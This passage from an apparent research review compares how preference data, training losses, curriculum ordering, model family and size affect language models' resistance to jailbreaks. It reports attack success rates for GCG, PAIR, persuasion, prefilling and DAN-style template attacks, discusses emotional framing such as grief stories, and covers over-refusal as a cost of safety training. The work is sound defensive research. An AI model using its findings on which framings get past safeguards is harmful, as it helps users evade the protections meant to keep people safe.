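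They also compared PPO with DPO on five of the data sets, using the same preference pairs for both. PPO's safety score was 2.3 points higher on average, but that lead came from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four data sets, the methods were never more than 0.7 points apart, and PPO was slightly behind on average. Preferences that favoured toxic responses reduced safety about half as much under PPO as under DPO. PPO may be more robust to bad labels, or it may have learned these ones less thoroughly.

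The safety score combines XSTest with ToxiGen, whose prompts are meant to provoke hateful text about particular groups. Neither contains jailbreaks, so a score of 92 is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a framing attack.

Ivison and colleagues also tested when PPO benefits from extra prompts that have no preference pairs, which is more relevant to framing. In their mathematics tests with the 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, prompts from other sources gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the test's own training set, the share of school-level problems the PPO-trained model solved rose from 46% to 62%. Adding sad stories to PPO's prompts might also achieve little if the reward model can't score the responses to them accurately.

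### Changing the responses under a fixed loss

Another experiment shows how much data can change safety when the loss stays the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT and then trained them with DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Only the response pairs differed. The table shows the ASR on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench for three of the models.

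| Preferred and rejected responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| The data set's original pairs, labeled by people | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| A larger model's, over the model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's, over the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
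| The data set's preferred response, over the model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% |

Llama 3.1 8B had four times the attack success rate when trained on the worst preference pairs as when trained on the best. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in these ways from general prompts, Llama's average on five general benchmarks stayed between 56% and 58%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the higher attack success rate.

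Wang and colleagues think the mixed pairs taught the models something other than safety. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and DPO's loss fell close to zero within a few steps. A model can reach that loss by copying GPT-4o's style without learning what makes a response safe. To find the feature responsible, they equalized the responses' length, cleaned up their formatting and matched their relevance to the prompt, but none of these changes helped. In the condition they tested, ASR started at 51% and ended between 49% and 60%.

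However, the labeling method changed along with the responses. A reward model ranked the model's own responses, while GPT-4o's response was labeled as preferred in every pair that included one. A reward model also ranked the responses from the pool of 11 models, and that data did much better than the pairs in which one source was always preferred, so the ranking may explain part of the benefit.

Whether a model's own responses make good training data may depend on how safe the model already is. This could explain why Wang's success with such responses seems to contradict Razin and colleagues' results. Razin's chat models already refused most requests before DPO, whereas Wang's models had been through only the researchers' own SFT, so their responses probably included more harmful answers to contrast with refusals.

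### DPO on two families and two sizes

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, kept the algorithm fixed at DPO and varied the amount and variety of data, the model family and the model size. They built the Egida collection by combining 2,949 harmful requests from nine public data sets with 20 jailbreak styles, which gave 61,830 prompts including the plain requests.

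The training and test prompts had no topics or jailbreak styles in common. For example, models were trained on requests about cybercrime and violence, then tested on requests about illegal weapons, fraud and health. Each training pair had an unsafe response from the model being trained and a safe response from one of two unrelated models, Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small.

The preferred response in these pairs always came from another model, as in the pairs that worked badly for Wang and colleagues. DPO still lowered the attack success rate on the unseen attacks by 10 to 30 points. One difference is that every pair here contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, whereas Wang and colleagues marked the stronger model's response as preferred because of its source.

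Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, although Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving steadily with more. Training cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

The researchers then varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to twelve. More variety lowered ASR in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. This implies that developers need not anticipate every framing a user might try.

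But the training and test attacks had a lot in common. The held-out styles were DAN (which asks the model to play an unrestricted character), seven template-based attacks from the tool FuzzLLM, and a scenario with a teacher. The training styles included nested fiction and instructions to behave badly. Many of these are framings in the broad sense, but none of the held-out styles relied on grief or pity. A model could learn to recognize the conventions of jailbreak templates and still give in to an ordinary-looking message from someone in mourning.

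An older experiment shows the risk of narrow training data more clearly. *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of harmful requests and attacks, also introduced R2D2, which trains a model to refuse requests carrying GCG's optimized suffixes. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it was built from the same base model with similar code. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on ordinary harmful requests.

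| Model | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 70.0% | 31.1% |
| R2D2 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 20.7% |

R2D2 training against suffixes almost eliminated compliance with plain requests, but persuasion still succeeded a fifth of the time. Nobody could have predicted this framing effect of about 20 points from the model's near-perfect refusal of plain requests. The comparison with Zephyr doesn't isolate the effect of R2D2, because Zephyr's developers had also used DPO. Zephyr's persuasion rate is also oddly low next to its plain rate, perhaps because the rewording changed the substance of some requests.

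### Same algorithm, different families

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 72 billion. The larger models were significantly safer before the extra training, but during it, model family mattered more than size. After training on 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B.

Meta and Alibaba had both used DPO on these models before releasing them, but the two families differed widely in how safe they were at the start and in how much they gained from more DPO. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the published technical reports that would explain the difference; both companies had pretrained on at least 15 trillion tokens. Prior DPO training is therefore a poor guide to how a released model will respond to a jailbreak.

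The comparison between the small Llama and the large Qwen is not entirely fair because their training differed. The large models used a learning rate ten times higher and batches of 64 examples, while the small ones used batches of 8. One pass through 1,000 examples therefore makes 125 updates for a small model and about 16 for a large one. The training pairs also differed, since each model trained on its own failures. Comparing the two small models is safer because they used the same settings, and Llama did better there too.

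Wang and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison because, in one condition, every model went through the same SFT and was then trained on the same human-labeled pairs.

| Model | ASR after DPO on the human-labeled pairs |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% |

The Qwen models were again the least safe, but two Mistral versions of the same size differed by 21 points, more than the gap between Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. "Family" is evidently a rough label for whatever happened in pretraining. The order of the families can also change. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with six DPO-style losses, Qwen 2.5 7B was safer than Llama 3 8B after ordinary DPO (14.4% against 22.9%).

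The 4% for Mistral v0.1 depends on how success was measured. GPT-4o gave 4% of the model's responses its highest score for harm, but a search for stock refusal phrases counted 90% of them as successful attacks. The model seems to have rarely refused in the usual words and to have given useless or only mildly harmful answers.

### What the extra safety cost

DPO improved safety more in Llama than in Qwen, but Llama was also more prone to over-refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With up to about 6,500 training examples, the refusal rate stayed fairly stable on three of the four models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the safest of the four, it rose above 20% at close to 4,000 examples. That model's written answers to knowledge questions also moved much further from the reference answers, although its multiple-choice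 scores held up.

The researchers then trained two of the models on much larger sets, adding requests from other sources. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the prompts in OR-Bench's main set and 70% of its hardest prompts. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusals did not rise even with 100,000 examples.

Part of Llama's apparently quicker learning may therefore be a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious. The results are also uncertain because the judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human annotators on only about 78% of verdicts. That was slightly better than the annotators' agreement with one another, but the measured success rates could still be far off when only a few percent of attacks succeed.

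### Reordering the same preference pairs

A developer can also change the result by reordering the same pairs. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether DPO works better when a model sees easy pairs before hard ones.

The researchers first cleaned their data by keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in their PKU-SafeRLHF data as unsafe. The label marks only the safer of two responses, so a preferred response can still be unsafe. In Anthropic's public preference data, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. These findings cast doubt on many earlier experiments.

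To measure difficulty, they had the untrained model answer each prompt and compared its answer ŷ with the two responses in the pair. A text-embedding model turned all three into vectors, and the score was a difference between two cosine similarities:

$$m = \cos(\hat{y}, y_w) - \cos(\hat{y}, y_l)$$

A high score means the model's own answer already resembles the safe response, so the pair is easy. The researchers sorted the pairs by this score and split them into three stages. Within each stage, training began with the easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones. After each stage, the trained model became the reference model for the next.

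The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. The first column is the average rate of harmful responses on three sets of plain requests, and the others are ASRs.

| Training | Plain requests | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 16.5% | 36.3% | 18.1% |
| Three stages, shuffled within each | 18.3% | 36.9% | 16.8% |
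| Full method | 13.9% | 29.1% | 10.4% |

Across five attacks, the full method cut the mean attack success rate from 33.6% to 22.7%. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts stayed close to zero, so greater caution doesn't obviously explain the drop.

The full method changes the reference model as well as the data, so its results can't be credited to the data alone. In the second row of the table, the pairs, loss, reference model and number of steps were the same as in ordinary DPO, and changing only the order of the pairs lowered each rate by more than 5 points.

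PAIR, which here rewrote each request in ordinary language up to ten times, was the exception among the five attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the full method and ordinary DPO were within one standard deviation of each other. PAIR is closer to a framing attack than GCG or prefilling, so this result matters most for emotional framing. It is also one of the least precise results, because the test used only 40 requests.

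All of these models started without safety training because the researchers used public versions from which other developers had removed it. On the original versions, the rate of harmful responses to plain requests was already 6.7% or lower with ordinary DPO, and the full method lowered it by at most 2.9 points. Most developers work with models that still have their safety training, so they should expect a smaller benefit.

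Kumar and colleagues also repeated the comparison on a data set about four times as large, built from BeaverTails. After ordinary DPO on this set, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 72.2% of plain requests, compared with 22.2% after training on the smaller set. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the amount of data matters, but they added more pairs of the same kind, whereas adding pairs of a worse kind can evidently leave a model much less safe.

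### Does size help against persuasion?

*HarmBench* found no correlation between model size and robustness within a family, but large differences between families, and this became a standard view. It tested six families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its persuasion tests, which used five of Zeng and colleagues' techniques, showed the same pattern.

| Family | 7 billion | 13 or 14 billion | 70 or 72 billion |
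|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen Chat | 10.3% | 9.2% | 14.6% |
| Orca 2 | 16.3% | 15.7% | – |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 16.1% | – |
| Baichuan 2 | 17.5% | 19.2% | – |
| Koala | 18.4% | 15.9% | – |

*HarmBench* reports much lower rates for Llama 2 than the 68% that Zeng and colleagues reported for the smallest Llama 2 model. Most of the gap arises because *HarmBench* averages over individual attempts, while Zeng and colleagues count whether any of 120 attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a 0.7% success rate per attempt would produce at least one success in 120 attempts 57% of the time.

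*HarmBench* concludes that training data and algorithms matter far more than model size. The evidence supports the claim about size, at least for models released by early 2024. It can't separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, because model families differ in both.

Newer studies disagree about size:

- *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between size and average ASR (+0.11). For two attacks that use meaningful text, though, larger models were more vulnerable (+0.44 and +0.50). The paper's explanation is that larger models understand such prompts better and follow instructions more closely.
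- *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that GCG's success rate rose from 33.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.3% at 32 billion. GPT models lost less robustness with scale.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found the opposite tendency, with larger models safer (−0.64). But it tested only seven models, and with so few, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.79 to be significant.

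None of these studies changed only the model's size. Kumar and colleagues came closer by running the same DPO training on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO left the larger models considerably less safe, while the full curriculum kept harmful responses between 2% and 8% at every size. If this holds up, the effect of size depends on how the developer trains the model. However, each result came from a single run, and a different developer had removed the original safety training from the 8-billion-parameter model than from the other two, so that model may have been harder to make safe again.

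Beacon, the GRPO-based method, also did well at every Qwen3 size tested. A good method can apparently work across a wide range of model sizes, even if size has some effect of its own.

The argument about understanding is most relevant to emotional framing. A larger model may understand a sad story better and so be more likely to help, but it may also be better at recognising that the story is irrelevant to the request. The correlations for meaningful text support the first possibility, but Garcia-Gasulla's larger models resisted role-play and templates better before the extra training, which supports the second.

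### Do data matter more than the algorithm?

The table compares the largest differences. Each row gives the lowest and highest rates of harmful responses in one experiment. The two rows on losses come from experiments by Janiak and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues.

| What varied | Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and ranking of the responses (Wang) | Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 64% |
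| Preference data set (Kumar) | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 72% |
| Loss: DPO, KTO or ORPO (Janiak) | LLaMA-7B | 3% | 50% |
| Loss: DPO or one of four variants (Yang) | Llama 3 8B | 2% | 31% |
| Base model, same pairs (Wang) | Six models | 4% | 41% |

Data made slightly more difference than the loss, with ranges of 48 and 50 points against 47 and 29. However, the experiments used different requests and judges, and a range from best to worst depends heavily on the worst option included. Ivison and colleagues' 14 data sets span 35 points on safety, but less than 4 without the two from Chatbot Arena. Similarly, better tuning of KTO and ORPO might have narrowed the gap between losses in Janiak's experiment.

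The effect of the data also depends on the algorithm. Four of Ivison and colleagues' safety scores show how much.

| Data set | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | 12.1 |
| Difference | 24.7 | 13.2 | |

The same four numbers can give different, equally valid estimates of how much data matter relative to the algorithm. Data matter about 40 times as much if the data sets are compared under DPO and the algorithms on StackExchange, but the two matter about equally if the data sets are compared under PPO and the algorithms on Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues' experiment is an even harder case. No single number can describe the effect of removing pairs of two unsafe responses, because doing so made DPO safer and PPO less safe.

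Researchers also differ on what counts as data and what counts as algorithm. Wang and colleagues treat training on a model's own responses as a choice of data, but in a comparison of PPO with DPO, it counts as part of PPO. Reclassifying Wang's best condition as a difference in algorithm would remove much of the apparent advantage of data without changing any result. The moving reference model in Kumar's curriculum is just as hard to classify.

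Two further papers give strong evidence that data matters, but only for general abilities. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained models with DPO on five public data sets while keeping all training settings fixed. A Llama 3.1 8B model's overall score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, depending on the data set. The tests included no harmful requests.

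Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the preferred responses matters more than the quality of the rejected ones. Better preferred responses raised the model's score on a test of general conversation by 7 to 9 points. When they kept the preferred responses the same and chose worse rejected ones to widen the gap, the score rose by only about 1 point. They recommend finding the best possible preferred responses and worrying less about the rejected ones.

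That advice may not carry over to safety. An obvious way to follow it is to use GPT-4o's answers as the preferred responses. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way complied with 56% of harmful requests, compared with 16% when it was trained on its own answers.
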